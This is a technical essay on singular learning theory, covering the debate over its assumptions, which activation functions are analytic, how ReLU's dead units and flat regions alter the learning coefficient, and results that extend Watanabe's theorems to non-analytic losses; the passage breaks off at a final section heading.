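In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse argues that the limit of infinite data cannot explain why networks generalize when they have more parameters than data points. In that limit, classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization for any learner that minimizes training error over a class of finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a model can label data. With little data, generalization depends on the prior and on the map from parameters to functions, and Skalse says singular learning theory "abstracts away from" both.

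He illustrates this with a 15-parameter model of quartic polynomials, in which the constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claims that λ is lower for a complicated solution than for a simple one, so learning would favor the wrong function.

The example doesn't work as stated. If the inputs take at least five values, K is comparable to the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters and contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. Only the multiplicity differs, and it favours the simpler function, with m = 11 for a constant and m = 7 for x⁴.

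Skalse's general point is still correct. The theorems allow a model to give a complicated function a lower λ than a simple one. One example is the one-parameter model f(x) = (1 − t³)x⁴. Near t = 0, where f is x⁴, K behaves like t⁶ and λ = 1/6. Near t = 1, where f is zero, K is quadratic and λ = 1/2.

Skalse mostly agrees with Murfet and colleagues about ReLU, because analytic activations can approximate it. He worries about combining a non-analytic loss with the infinite-data limit. In the loss a²b², the two valleys widen towards the point where they cross, and the posterior eventually concentrates there. In the non-analytic loss min(a², b²), the valleys keep the same width and the posterior spreads along both axes, although the exponent is 1/2 in both cases.

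Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter map together. Skalse's polynomial example relies on this, because it changes the map to change λ. Forré finds λ/n a satisfying answer to the question of a Bayesian learner's average error as n goes to infinity. Practitioners usually train by gradient descent and ask about finite samples, and he thinks Skalse should have stated that difference at the start.

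Forré is right about the definition, but Skalse's objection still holds in a narrower form. All smooth priors that are positive on the optimal set give the same λ, so the choice among them affects only the bounded remainder. At small n, that remainder can determine which function is favored.

In the same discussion, Murfet separated two questions. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how an overparameterized model can generalize at all, but he agreed with Skalse that it does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. Even for the first question, he listed three unresolved issues: the infinite-data limit, the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and whether relatively finite variance holds in practice.

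### The theory as a guide to measurement

Murfet also wrote there that the validity of asymptotics is "an empirical question", and that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well at fairly small n in a toy model. He left open whether it helps with large language models. Much of the recent applied work, including that of Lau and colleagues on the LLC, also treats validity as an empirical question. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) treated neighbourhoods of points along a training run as separate small Bayesian models.

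Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the approach in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. They centre a Gaussian prior on the trained weights, sample nearby weights, and compute a susceptibility, which measures how the average loss over those samples responds to a small change in the data distribution. To leading order, the susceptibility is a covariance. Its definition uses a fixed n and doesn't require an analytic loss or a power law for volumes, so it is defined for a ReLU network whether or not λ exists.

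They defend the measurements by pointing to predictions made from them. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to generate random 16×16 grids in which occupied cells connect the bottom to the top. The susceptibility suggested that the model would learn this connection more easily from sparser grids, and retraining on data weighted towards sparse grids did speed up learning. The loss and the size of its gradient indicated this choice less clearly. Hitchcock and colleagues say they did not systematically test how the results depend on the sampler's settings.

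A successful prediction of this kind supports the measurement but provides little evidence about singularities. Vaintrob admires this line of work but argues that it doesn't depend on singular geometry. He would rather call it thermodynamics, since free energies and susceptibilities exist in any Bayesian model. To support the theory specifically, a measurement would have to confirm a prediction that can be made only from the geometry, such as a known λ or the sample size at which the posterior moves from one solution to another.

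### Where the views part

Whether λ exists for the loss matters most to those who call the gaps technical. A proof that ReLU losses obey the volume law, with an error of λ/n, would prove them right, while a realistic architecture whose low-loss volume follows no power law would count against them. Neither result would affect the arguments of Vaintrob, whose example has a well-defined λ, or Hitchcock and colleagues, who don't need one.

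The next dispute is whether the optimum lies at finite weights. *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (2026) describes two tanh units with incoming weights 1 + h and 1 and outgoing weights 1/h and −1/h. As h shrinks, their sum approaches t·tanh′(t), while the outgoing weights grow without bound. If the best available function is a limit of this kind, no w0 exists. Murfet and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a compact W, and Vaintrob by regularizing the outgoing weights. Researchers who measure locally start from trained weights, which are finite but might grow without bound if training continued. If the weights settle during long training, that would favour the technical view. If the loss keeps falling only because the weights keep growing, a local measurement may still be useful, but it doesn't describe an optimum.

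Skalse expects the choice of prior to matter at realistic n, even where it leaves λ unchanged. In local measurement, a Gaussian around the trained weights replaces the prior, and the researcher chooses its width. If the estimates stay the same over a wide range of widths, that would suggest they reflect the network's geometry; if they change with the width, they more likely reflect the prior.

The three camps have argued least about whether the data obey a usable limit law. Vaintrob computes the infinite-data loss directly, and Hitchcock and colleagues define their posterior with the expected loss, so neither quantity depends on sampling noise or on dependence between data points. The technical view is right only if both are harmless. Evidence that the scaled noise stays bounded on real training data would support this view, and evidence that the variance condition fails would weaken it.

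The views differ most sharply on sample size, which may also be the easiest point to test. For a network whose λ is known, researchers can plot λ̂ against log n. If the curve levels off at λ within the size of real datasets, that would answer Vaintrob's objection. If it is still rising at that size, and rises further in wider networks, he is right about those networks. The measurements could still be worth making in that case if they continue to predict how networks behave.

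## Which activation functions are analytic, and what ReLU breaks

Most large language models now in use have analytic activation functions, so they avoid the usual objection to applying Watanabe's theorems to neural networks, which is that ReLU has a kink. ReLU and its relatives do violate the analyticity condition, but the effect varies by model. The kink can leave λ unchanged, but it can also reduce λ to zero, which is impossible when K is analytic unless K is zero everywhere.

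### Sorting the activations

An activation function is the fixed nonlinear function that a network applies to the weighted input of each hidden unit. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Since the exponential and the logarithm are analytic, so are the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), tanh, softplus log(1 + e^x) and SiLU x/(1 + e^(−x)).

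GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. It is a common mistake to list it as non-analytic, perhaps because Φ has no elementary formula, or because a plot of GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. But Φ is the integral of a function whose Taylor series converges everywhere. Integrating that series term by term gives

xΦ(x) = x/2 + (x² − x⁴/6 + x⁶/40 − …)/√(2π)

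and this converges for every x. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) has the full proofs for GELU, SiLU and the sigmoid. In one respect GELU is better behaved than the others, since the series of SiLU and tanh around zero converge only for |x| below π and π/2. (They are still analytic, because the definition only asks for convergence near each point.) Many implementations replace Φ with a formula built from tanh. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 3 uses an approximate GELU of this kind. The tanh version is analytic as well.

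SwiGLU multiplies one linear function of the input by the SiLU of another, and GeGLU does the same with GELU. Both gated units are analytic because they are products of analytic functions.

ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs), squared ReLU and ELU (x for positive inputs, e^x − 1 for negative ones) are all non-analytic because each follows one analytic formula to the left of zero and a different one to the right. No analytic function on the real line can do this, since its values on any short interval determine it everywhere else. A continuous slope isn't enough to make a function analytic. Squared ReLU and ELU both have one, but their second derivatives jump at zero.

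The original transformer used ReLU, BERT and GPT-2 used GELU, and modern models mostly use SwiGLU, according to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* lists the activations of 18 language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all of these activations are analytic. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated unit.

Some large models are exceptions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses squared ReLU in its mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The same model family includes *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion parameters. *Training nGPT* (2026) describes squared ReLU as part of the Nemotron 3 architecture and compares it with SwiGLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's training loss was up to 1% lower. Switching to SwiGLU both adds a gate and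 removes the kink, so we can't tell whether the kink contributed to squared ReLU's higher loss.

An analytic activation makes the network's output analytic in the weights for each input. But K is an average over inputs, and averaging can destroy analyticity if the inputs are unbounded. One example is the model y = tanh(wx) + noise, with Gaussian x and a true function of zero. The Taylor coefficients of K at w = 0 then contain the moments of x, which grow so fast that the series diverges for every nonzero w. This is harmless here because K is still w² times a positive function, and Watanabe remarks in his 2022 review that the same theory follows whenever K is an analytic function times a positive one. Bounded inputs, such as pixel values or tokens from a finite vocabulary, don't cause this problem.

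### A kink that makes no difference

Murfet and colleagues give a minimal example of a ReLU model whose K is not analytic. The model's output is ReLU(x − b), the true value of b is 0, and the inputs are uniform on the interval from −N to N. Up to a constant factor, K(b) is the integral of the squared difference between ReLU(x − b) and ReLU(x). When b is positive, the two functions differ by x between 0 and b, and by b from there to N. The first stretch contributes b³/3 and the second b²(N − b). The calculation for negative b is similar, and the result is

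K(b) = Nb² − (2/3)b³ for 0 ≤ b ≤ N

K(b) = Nb² − (1/3)b³ for −N ≤ b ≤ 0

At b = 0, both formulas have value 0, slope 0 and second derivative 2N, but their third derivatives are −4 and −2. K is therefore twice continuously differentiable, but not three times differentiable at b = 0.

None of this affects the exponent. K(b) equals b² times a factor that stays between N/3 and 4N/3, so the width of the region where K ≤ ε lies between constant multiples of √ε, and λ = 1/2 with m = 1. The kink first appears in the next term of the width, which to that order is 2s(1 + s/(12N)), where s = √(ε/N). An analytic K with the same leading term would have no correction proportional to s, because its cubic term would widen one side by as much as it narrowed the other. The correction's effect on the free energy vanishes as n grows.

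The fluctuation half of the proof also works here. It requires dividing the log density ratio by b, which means dividing ReLU(x − b) − ReLU(x) by b. That quotient always lies between −1 and 0. As b approaches 0, it tends to −1 for positive x and to 0 for negative x. The limit depends on the sign of b only at x = 0, which has probability zero. The noise therefore stays bounded, and the free energy formula holds for this model even though f is not analytic in b.

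The volume law does not need smoothing over inputs, as long as K lies between two positive multiples of an analytic function. V(ε) then has the same λ and m as for that function, however rough K is. For example, if x takes only the values −1, 0 and 1, with equal probability, K is proportional to b² for small positive b and to 2b² for small negative b. Its second derivative jumps at b = 0, but λ is still 1/2.

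### Units that switch off

ReLU's more serious effect comes from the half-line on which it is exactly zero. Consider a model with a single weight w, uniform between −1 and 1, whose output is ReLU(w) plus standard Gaussian noise, and let the true output be zero. Then K = w²/2 for positive w and K = 0 for all negative w, so

V(ε) = 1/2 + √(ε/2)

As ε shrinks, this tends to 1/2 instead of 0, so λ = 0. This can't happen when K is analytic, because the zero set of an analytic function on a connected domain is either the whole domain or a set of volume zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) uses the same fact to study when two prompts lead a transformer to the same internal state.

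Watanabe's formulas still describe this model correctly if we set λ = 0. Half of the prior mass is on parameters that fit the truth perfectly, so the free energy exceeds nL_n(w0) by about log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. In a regular model with one parameter, the corresponding penalty is ½ log n, which is 4.6 at n = 10,000. The Bayes generalization error in the ReLU model shrinks faster than 1/n.

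The same thing happens to hidden units in real networks, and practitioners call these dead units. Take a unit q·ReLU(wx + b) with inputs between −1 and 1. It outputs zero for every input when b is below −|w|. If w and b are uniform between −1 and 1, a quarter of the prior satisfies this condition. If the network doesn't need the unit, its three parameters therefore add at most log 4, or about 1.4, to the free energy at any n. With SiLU instead, the unit outputs zero for every input only if q = 0 or w = b = 0, and on its own it has λ = 1/2.

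This is one reason λ can stop growing with width in a ReLU network, as Gerraty observed in some such networks. Once the network has enough units to represent the true function, further units can stay in their off regions without raising λ. Each can still add up to 1.4 to the remainder in this example, so a very wide network might have a large penalty that λ does not include.

The next table compares activations in the one-weight model, with output σ(w) and a true output of zero.

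| Activation σ | Analytic? | Behaviour at zero | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, SiLU, GELU | Yes | All derivatives continuous | 1/2 |
| ELU | No | Second derivative jumps | 1/2 |
| Leaky ReLU | No | Slope jumps | 1/2 |
| ReLU | No | Slope jumps | 0 |
| Squared ReLU | No | Second derivative jumps | 0 |

The sharpness of the kink makes no difference here. Squared ReLU is smoother than leaky ReLU but, unlike leaky ReLU, it has an off region, where its output is zero.

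Leaky ReLU can also cause problems, because a unit whose kink lies outside the range of the inputs is linear on all of them, and other linear parts of the network can cancel it. Suppose the output is c + dx + qσ(wx + b), again with inputs between −1 and 1 and a true function of zero. For leaky ReLU, there is an open set of values of q, w and b for which c and d can cancel the unit exactly. This leaves only two constraints, so λ = 1. A SiLU or GELU unit has some curvature unless q or w is zero, which adds a term like q²w⁴ to K and raises λ to 5/4.

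### Flat functions

For K = exp(−1/w²), the earlier example of a smooth function that is not analytic, V(ε) shrinks like 1/√(log(1/ε)) and the free energy penalty grows like ½ log log n, which is 1.3 at a million data points and 1.7 at a trillion. A researcher who estimated λ from the slope of the penalty against log n would get 1/(2 log n), which is 0.036 at a million data points and 0.018 at a trillion. The estimate would keep falling toward zero as n grows.

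A ReLU unit can produce this seemingly artificial case. Suppose the output is ReLU(wx − 1), the inputs are standard Gaussian and the true function is zero. The unit is active only when wx > 1, which is extremely rare for small w, and K then behaves like |w|⁵ exp(−1/(2w²)) up to a constant. If w is uniform between −1 and 1, about 28% of the prior has K below 10⁻⁶ and about 17% has K below 10⁻¹². If the inputs were bounded, the unit would be off for all of them when w was small enough, giving an ordinary region where K is exactly zero. With Gaussian inputs, the unit has a positive probability of being active for every nonzero w, and the prior volume where K is below a small threshold does not follow a power law.

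Flatness can also combine with ordinary behaviour. Kamimoto and Nose (2018), in *Non-Polar Singularities of Local Zeta Functions in Some Smooth Case*, study a family of smooth functions of two variables that includes K = y² + exp(−1/x²). Here √ε limits y and 1/√(log(1/ε)) limits x, so

V(ε) ≈ √ε (log 1/ε)^(−1/2)

The exponent λ is still 1/2, but the free energy penalty becomes ½ log n + ½ log log n. To match Watanabe's formula, the multiplicity m would have to be 1/2, but his m is always a positive integer. In his proof, m is the order of the largest pole of the zeta function, and Kamimoto and Nose prove that the leading singularity for such functions is not a pole.

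If there are finitely many possible inputs, ReLU cannot produce flat functions. For a fixed finite set of inputs, *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) divides the parameter space, apart from a negligible set, into finitely many open regions according to which units are active on which inputs. Within a region, each ReLU acts on each input as either zero or the identity, so the output of a network with a linear last layer is a polynomial in the weights. With Gaussian noise, K is also a polynomial on each region. A polynomial can be zero throughout a region, as with dead units, but it can't approach zero faster than every power. Language models with a limited context also have finitely many possible inputs, but a softmax output makes K analytic on each region instead of polynomial. Existing theorems use this kind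 of structure to recover the volume law, and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) sets out to calculate λ for three-layer ReLU networks.

### Replacing ReLU with a nearby analytic function

Murfet and colleagues and Skalse thought the problem with ReLU was minor because analytic functions can approximate it. SiLU with sharpness τ, x/(1 + e^(−τx)), differs from ReLU by at most 0.28/τ, and Watanabe's volume law applies at every τ if the inputs are bounded. Replacing ReLU with SiLU gives the right answer for the shifted ReLU, since both versions have λ = 1/2, but not when units switch off.

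In the one-weight model, the sharpened SiLU is zero only at w = 0. Near that point K is about w²/8, so λ = 1/2 for every τ, while ReLU has λ = 0. The difference comes from the negative weights. At w = −1 the loss is about ½e^(−2τ), which a learner can't distinguish from zero until n is around 2e^(2τ). The table gives V(ε), the share of the prior within ε of optimal.

| ε | ReLU | SiLU, τ = 100 | SiLU, τ = 10 | SiLU, τ = 1 |
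|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.379 | 0.028 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.501 | 0.488 | 0.200 | 0.0028 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.064 | 0.00028 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.000028 | 0.000028 |

Ordinary SiLU (τ = 1) follows the square-root law from the first row. With τ = 10, the volume shrinks slowly at first, then drops sharply to the τ = 1 value once ε falls below 10⁻⁹. With τ = 100, that drop would come only after about 10⁸⁷ data points. The limits in n and τ therefore do not commute. Taking n to infinity first gives λ = 1/2 for every τ, while taking τ to infinity first gives λ = 0. Watanabe's formula holds for each fixed τ only because its bounded remainder can be about as large as τ.

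Murfet and colleagues compared estimates of λ for small ReLU and SiLU networks, using τ = 100 and 1,000 data points, and the estimates agreed closely. At τ = 100 the two activations differ by at most 0.003, which is far too little to detect from 1,000 noisy observations unless the outgoing weights are large. We should therefore expect the estimates to agree at that sample size even if the true values of λ differ.

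The same obstacle arises outside Bayesian learning. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, studies the stability of training with smooth activations that approach ReLU and have slopes of at most 1. He proves that any global bound on how quickly the gradient of the loss changes must grow without limit as the activations approach ReLU. In Bayesian learning too, a result for smooth activations transfers to ReLU only if its constants stay bounded as the activations approach ReLU.

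Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that for an analytic loss, the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at a local minimum is at most twice the local learning coefficient λ. In the one-weight model with sharpened SiLU, both sides of this inequality equal 1. With ReLU, λ is 0 and the second derivative at w = 0 is 1 from the right and 0 from the left, so the inequality fails if we use the right-hand value. In their experiments, GELU networks roughly satisfied the bound, but ReLU networks did not clearly do so. At some of the points they tested, a unit's incoming weights were zero, which puts a ReLU unit exactly at its kink for every input.

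Analytic activations can also behave almost like ReLU, which matters for current models. At an input of −5, exact GELU returns about −0.0000014. With an outgoing weight of 1 and noise of variance 1, a learner would need around 10¹² data points to distinguish this from zero. For SiLU, the figure is about 1,800 data points at −5 and 10 million at −10. A GELU network can therefore satisfy the analyticity condition even though many of its units are indistinguishable from dead ones on any dataset of ordinary size. For those units, the ReLU value of λ predicts the learning curve better than the exact GELU value.

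## Results that reach ReLU and other non-analytic losses

Several theorems give λ, or a bound on it, without assuming that the loss is analytic. Most of them extend only the volume half of Watanabe's proof, which derives λ, and not the fluctuation half, which controls the noise in the log-likelihood. Even so, there is an upper bound on the expected free energy of deep ReLU networks, and a short argument recovers the free energy formula itself when the data can take only finitely many values.

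### Comparison with an analytic loss

The simplest way to handle a non-analytic loss is to compare it with an analytic one, using a rule that Watanabe lists among the basic properties of λ. If K1 is at most a constant times K2, and the prior is the same, then λ1 ≤ λ2, because a smaller loss leaves more parameters below any given ε. Applying the rule in both directions shows that a loss between two positive multiples of an analytic function has the same λ as that function, which is the result used for the shifted ReLU.

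The volume law may have no constant in front, even when λ is well defined. Let K = w²(2 + sin(log|w|)), with w uniform between −1 and 1. K lies between w² and 3w², so λ = 1/2. But V(ε)/√ε keeps oscillating between 0.58 and 1, repeating each time ε falls by a factor of about 290,000, and the slope of log V against log ε oscillates between 0.39 and 0.70. The free energy formula still holds, because its remainder only has to stay bounded. The λ/n law fails, because n times the error should keep oscillating around 1/2 instead of converging to it. Watanabe remarks that his theory still follows when K is an analytic function times a positive one. At least for the λ/n law, the positive function must therefore also be continuous.

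Some ReLU losses are not comparable to any analytic function. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, the true function is ReLU(x), and the learner adds up two hidden units, each active to the right of its own kink. The learner fits perfectly if both kinks are at 0 and the two slopes, both positive, add up to 1. Moving the kinks apart by δ, with the total slope and the slope-weighted average position of the kinks fixed, changes the output only between the kinks. The change is of order δ on an interval of length δ, so K grows like |δ|³. An error A in the total slope or B in the average position changes the output at every input further to the right, which adds a term of order A² or B² to K. K is therefore comparable to A² + B² + |δ|³, and the local learning coefficient is 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3.

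No nonnegative analytic function of one variable behaves like |δ|³ near zero, because the leading power of such a function must be even. Comparing |δ|³ with δ² and δ⁴ shows only that 5/4 ≤ λ ≤ 3/2.

Comparison repairs only the volume half of the argument, and the same example shows how the other half, which concerns the fluctuation ξ_n, can fail. With A = B = 0, dividing f by √K gives a function of height around δ^(−1/2), concentrated on the inputs between the kinks. As δ shrinks, this function depends on fewer data points and approaches no limit, so ξ_n has no value at δ = 0, and no change of coordinates can give it one. The fluctuation is probably still harmless, because the posterior spreads over separations of about n^(−1/3), where nK is around 1. At that separation, roughly n^(2/3) data points fall between the kinks, which is enough for the central limit theorem. The free energy formula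 should then hold near these parameters with λ = 4/3, but a proof would have to work at separations of about n^(−1/3) instead of on the optimal set.

### An upper bound for deep ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, settle for an upper bound, which lets them avoid the noise entirely. The tool is Jensen's inequality, as in the earlier upper bound for analytic K. Suppose q is realizable, and let S be the entropy of y given x. Then

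E[F_n] = nS − E[log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw]

Choose any probability density r(w) that does not depend on the data. If we write the integral as an average over r, Jensen's inequality for the logarithm gives

−log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≤ n ∫ K_n(w) r(w) dw + D(r‖φ)

where D(r‖φ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from r to the prior. Taking the expectation over datasets turns K_n into K. The right-hand side is smallest when r is proportional to exp(−nK)φ, and for that r the inequality becomes

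E[F_n] ≤ nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw

This bound holds at every n, however rough K is. Restricting the integral to a set U on which K ≤ c/n gives a weaker but simpler bound, in which E[F_n] is at most nS + c minus the logarithm of the prior probability of U. To bound the expected free energy from above, it is therefore enough to find a set of parameters that has high prior probability and on which K is at most c/n.

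In the theorem, the true function is a ReLU network. The learner has at least as many layers as the true network, each at least as wide as its counterpart, and any extra layers are at least as wide as the true network's last hidden layer. To build U, Nagayasu and Watanabe require some of the learner's weights to match the true network to within about 1/√n. Each of these weights adds ½ log n to the bound. The other weights can vary over ranges that don't depend on n, so they affect only the bound's constant term.

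Surplus units have this freedom because they can output zero. A unit does so whenever its incoming weights and bias are all negative, since the ReLU units below it never output a negative number. Its outgoing weights can then take any value. A surplus layer can also leave the network's function unchanged, because ReLU doesn't alter positive numbers. A layer with positive signals therefore acts as a linear map, which the final layer's weights can undo.

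The result is

E[F_n] ≤ nS + λ_ReLU log n + C

For bounded or nonnegative inputs, λ_ReLU is half the number of weights and biases in the true network. A true network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 3 × 3 = 9 parameters in the hidden layer and 4 in the output layer, so λ_ReLU = 13/2 = 6.5. A learner with three hidden layers of 100 units each has 20,601 parameters, so d/2 is about 10,300, but the bound on the coefficient of log n is still 6.5.

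The constant C does depend on the learner. In the second hidden layer, the construction makes 100 weights and a bias negative for each of 97 surplus units. If the prior is symmetric about zero and independent across weights, those 9,797 signs add about 6,800 to C. But the surplus units in the first layer already output zero, so each surplus unit in the second layer needs only its bias and its three weights from live units to be negative. This reduces the addition to about 270, which is still larger than 6.5 log n, about 90 at a million data points. The theorem rules out a large coefficient of log n, but at realistic sample sizes the constant can make up most of the bound.

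For general inputs, the bound is much weaker. If inputs can be arbitrarily large in every direction, a unit in the first hidden layer is off for all of them only if its incoming weights are exactly zero. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead require the weights from surplus first-layer units to the true units in the next layer to be within 1/√n of zero. With 100 units in the learner's first hidden layer, this adds 97 weights to the count, and λ_ReLU rises to (97 + 13)/2 = 55.

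For Gaussian inputs, the bound of 55 is too high. As the flat-function example showed, a ReLU unit with a negative bias and small incoming weights is hardly ever active. If those weights are smaller than about 1/√(log n), the unit contributes less than 1/n to K. With two inputs, such weights have prior probability of order 1/log n, so each surplus unit adds about log log n instead of ½ log n. The coefficient of log n is then at most 6.5 again. At a million data points, the 97 units add about 255 instead of 670, leaving out constants.

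Even 6.5 is only an upper bound, because U leaves out many good parameters. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the network's output. Three of the 13 parameters are therefore redundant, and counting the remaining constraints gives 5. Proving a matching lower bound would also require controlling the noise, which this method avoids.

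Nagayasu and Watanabe conclude from the bound that the generalization error is at most λ_ReLU/n to leading order, provided that it has an asymptotic expansion. A weaker result holds without this assumption. The expected errors of the first n predictions add up to E[F_n] − nS, so their total is at most λ_ReLU log n + C.

If the truth is not a ReLU network but some ReLU network w* comes close to it, the bound still applies but rises by at most 2nK(w*). For example, the increase is at most 0.2 when K(w*) is one millionth and n is 100,000. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that their inequality still holds if K(w*) shrinks faster than 1/n.

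### Exact values for one hidden layer

Miki Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* aims for exact values of λ instead of bounds. Its theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian noise and no output bias. Such a network is linear within any region of inputs where the same units are active. Mathematicians already know λ for linear networks, so Aoyagi splits the input space into these regions to reduce the ReLU problem to several linear ones.

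The theorem first removes every unit that, near the true parameter, is off for all inputs. It then divides the remaining hidden units into groups. Each group contributes the learning coefficient of a linear network with the group's widths and one extra input for the bias, and λ is the sum of these coefficients. The multiplicity m is one plus the sum of the groups' values of m − 1.

In the simplest case, the rank r of the linear map that a group has to represent equals the number of outputs or the number of hidden units in the group. With M outputs and N inputs, the group then contributes

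r(M + N + 1 − r)/2

In the network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, each hidden unit forms its own group with r = 1 and contributes 3/2, so λ = 4.5. Nagayasu and Watanabe's count for the same network, without the output bias, is 6. The three rescalings account for the difference, at 1/2 each.

Surplus units that are switched off add nothing, so λ stays at 4.5 or less however wide the learner is. Smooth activations have no such off state, and the available bounds grow with width. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for analytic activations in networks without biases. For SiLU with two inputs, one output and three true units, the bound is 20.1 when the learner has 100 hidden units and 73.3 when it has 1,000. The true values could be lower.

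Aoyagi also treats a softmax output. Softmax depends only on the differences between the network's outputs, so M outputs count as M − 1. This version models the data as the softmax probabilities plus Gaussian noise, which is not the usual likelihood for a classifier.

The proof has a gap because it treats the regions as fixed while the weights vary. This is harmless if each true kink belongs to one learner unit. Moving that unit's kink by δ changes the output by order δ on its whole active side, which raises the loss by order δ², while the small strip where the region itself has changed adds only order δ³. But when two live units share a true kink, the strip's contribution can't be ignored. In the two-unit example above, the theorem puts both units in one group with r = 1 and gives 1 × (1 + 2 − 1)/2 = 1, while the direct calculation gave 4/3. The theorem's value is 1/3 too low because it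 leaves out the loss from separating the kinks. The learning coefficient of the whole model is still 1 in that example, because one unit can fit the truth with the other switched off.

Aoyagi's theorem concerns the volume half. For the fluctuation half, the paper assumes relatively finite variance and adopts Watanabe's factorization of f, which he proved for analytic f.

### Volumes of subanalytic sets

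A more general method handles piecewise functions directly. It applies to subanalytic functions, whose graphs are projections of bounded sets defined by analytic equations and inequalities. Piecewise polynomials on bounded sets are examples. A slightly larger class, the constructible functions, consists of finite sums of products of subanalytic functions and logarithms of positive subanalytic functions. Cluckers and Miller (2009) prove in *Stability Under Integration of Sums of Products of Real Globally Subanalytic Functions* that integrating a constructible function over some of its variables gives a constructible function of the others.

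Their paper isn't about statistics, but the theorem applies to the prior volume, which is an integral:

V(ε) = ∫ 1[K(w) ≤ ε] φ(w) dw

Here 1[K(w) ≤ ε] is 1 where the inequality holds and 0 elsewhere. The following argument uses their theorem, but they do not state its conclusion. If K and the prior are subanalytic on a compact subanalytic set W, then the integrand is a subanalytic function of w and ε together, so V is a constructible function of ε.

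Near zero, a constructible function of one variable is a finite sum of terms, each the product of a rational power of ε, a nonnegative integer power of log(1/ε), and a factor that tends to a nonzero constant. The largest term gives Watanabe's volume law, with λ rational and m a positive integer. The only new possibility is λ = 0, as with dead units. The argument excludes flat functions, whose volumes involve negative powers of the logarithm, and the endless oscillation of V(ε)/√ε in the earlier example. It allows the value 4/3 for the two shared kinks. Together with Jensen's inequality, the argument also gives Watanabe's free energy formula as an upper bound.

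K is always subanalytic for ReLU networks with finitely many possible inputs, because it is then piecewise polynomial or piecewise analytic.

With continuous inputs, K is an integral, and Cluckers and Miller's theorem guarantees only that it is constructible, so it could contain logarithms. K has no logarithms in ReLU regression when the true function is also a ReLU network and the inputs are uniform on a box. Each activation region is a polytope whose corners are rational functions of the weights. We can cut the polytope into simplices, and the integral of a polynomial over a simplex is a polynomial in the corners, up to sign. K is therefore piecewise rational for networks of any fixed depth.

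Other input distributions do put logarithms into K. Suppose two inputs lie in the unit square with density proportional to 1/(x1 + x2), the model's output is ReLU(t − x1) with t uniform between 0 and 1, and the true function is zero. The density of x1 alone then grows like log(1/x1) near zero, and K behaves like t³ log(1/t). Solving K = ε for t gives

V(ε) ≈ c ε^(1/3) (log 1/ε)^(−1/3)

so λ = 1/3, but m would have to be 2/3. With one parameter we can do this by hand. With many parameters, the set where K ≤ ε is no longer subanalytic, and the integration theorem does not apply.

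Enlarging the class of functions doesn't solve the problem. *Mellin Transforms of Power-Constructible Functions* (Cluckers, Comte and colleagues, 2023) discusses the functions definable from the exponential and from analytic functions on bounded boxes. This class contains every constructible function, but it isn't closed under integration. For example, it doesn't contain the integral of exp(−t²) from 0 to x, which is the error function up to a constant. Gaussian inputs produce integrals of this kind, which is consistent with the flat losses these inputs can cause.

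For subanalytic K, a theorem by Cluckers and colleagues on integrals of powers recovers another step of the volume half. It implies that ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw extends to the whole complex plane, with no singularities except poles at rational numbers. The integral covers only parameters where K is positive, so it excludes dead regions. In the one-weight ReLU model, where V(ε) = 1/2 + √(ε/2), the largest pole is at −1/2, so it gives the exponent of the second term and not λ, which is 0.

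The fluctuation half usually needs a separate argument, but it is easy when each data point can take only finitely many values. Let the values be j = 1, …, J with probabilities q_j, and let p_j be their frequencies in the sample. Then

ξ_n(w) = −√n Σ (p_j − q_j) f(j,w)/√K(w)

Under relatively finite variance, each ratio |f(j,w)|/√K(w) is at most a constant divided by √q_j. The noise ξ_n is therefore bounded in probability uniformly in w, with no condition on the activation function. Its term in the exponent, √(nK) ξ_n, is at most nK/2 + ξ_n²/2, so it can change the integral ∫ exp(−nK_n)φ only by a bounded factor and a rescaling of n. The volume law then gives the full free energy formula, with its O_p(1) remainder.

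This repairs both halves for a ReLU language model with a limited context, bounded weights and a subanalytic prior, if the variance condition holds. The bound on the remainder is again looser, because the bound on ξ_n grows with J. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of only two tokens, J is about 10¹⁴. The argument also doesn't prove the λ/n law, which needs the noise to converge to a Gaussian process, not just stay bounded.

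### Smooth losses that are not analytic

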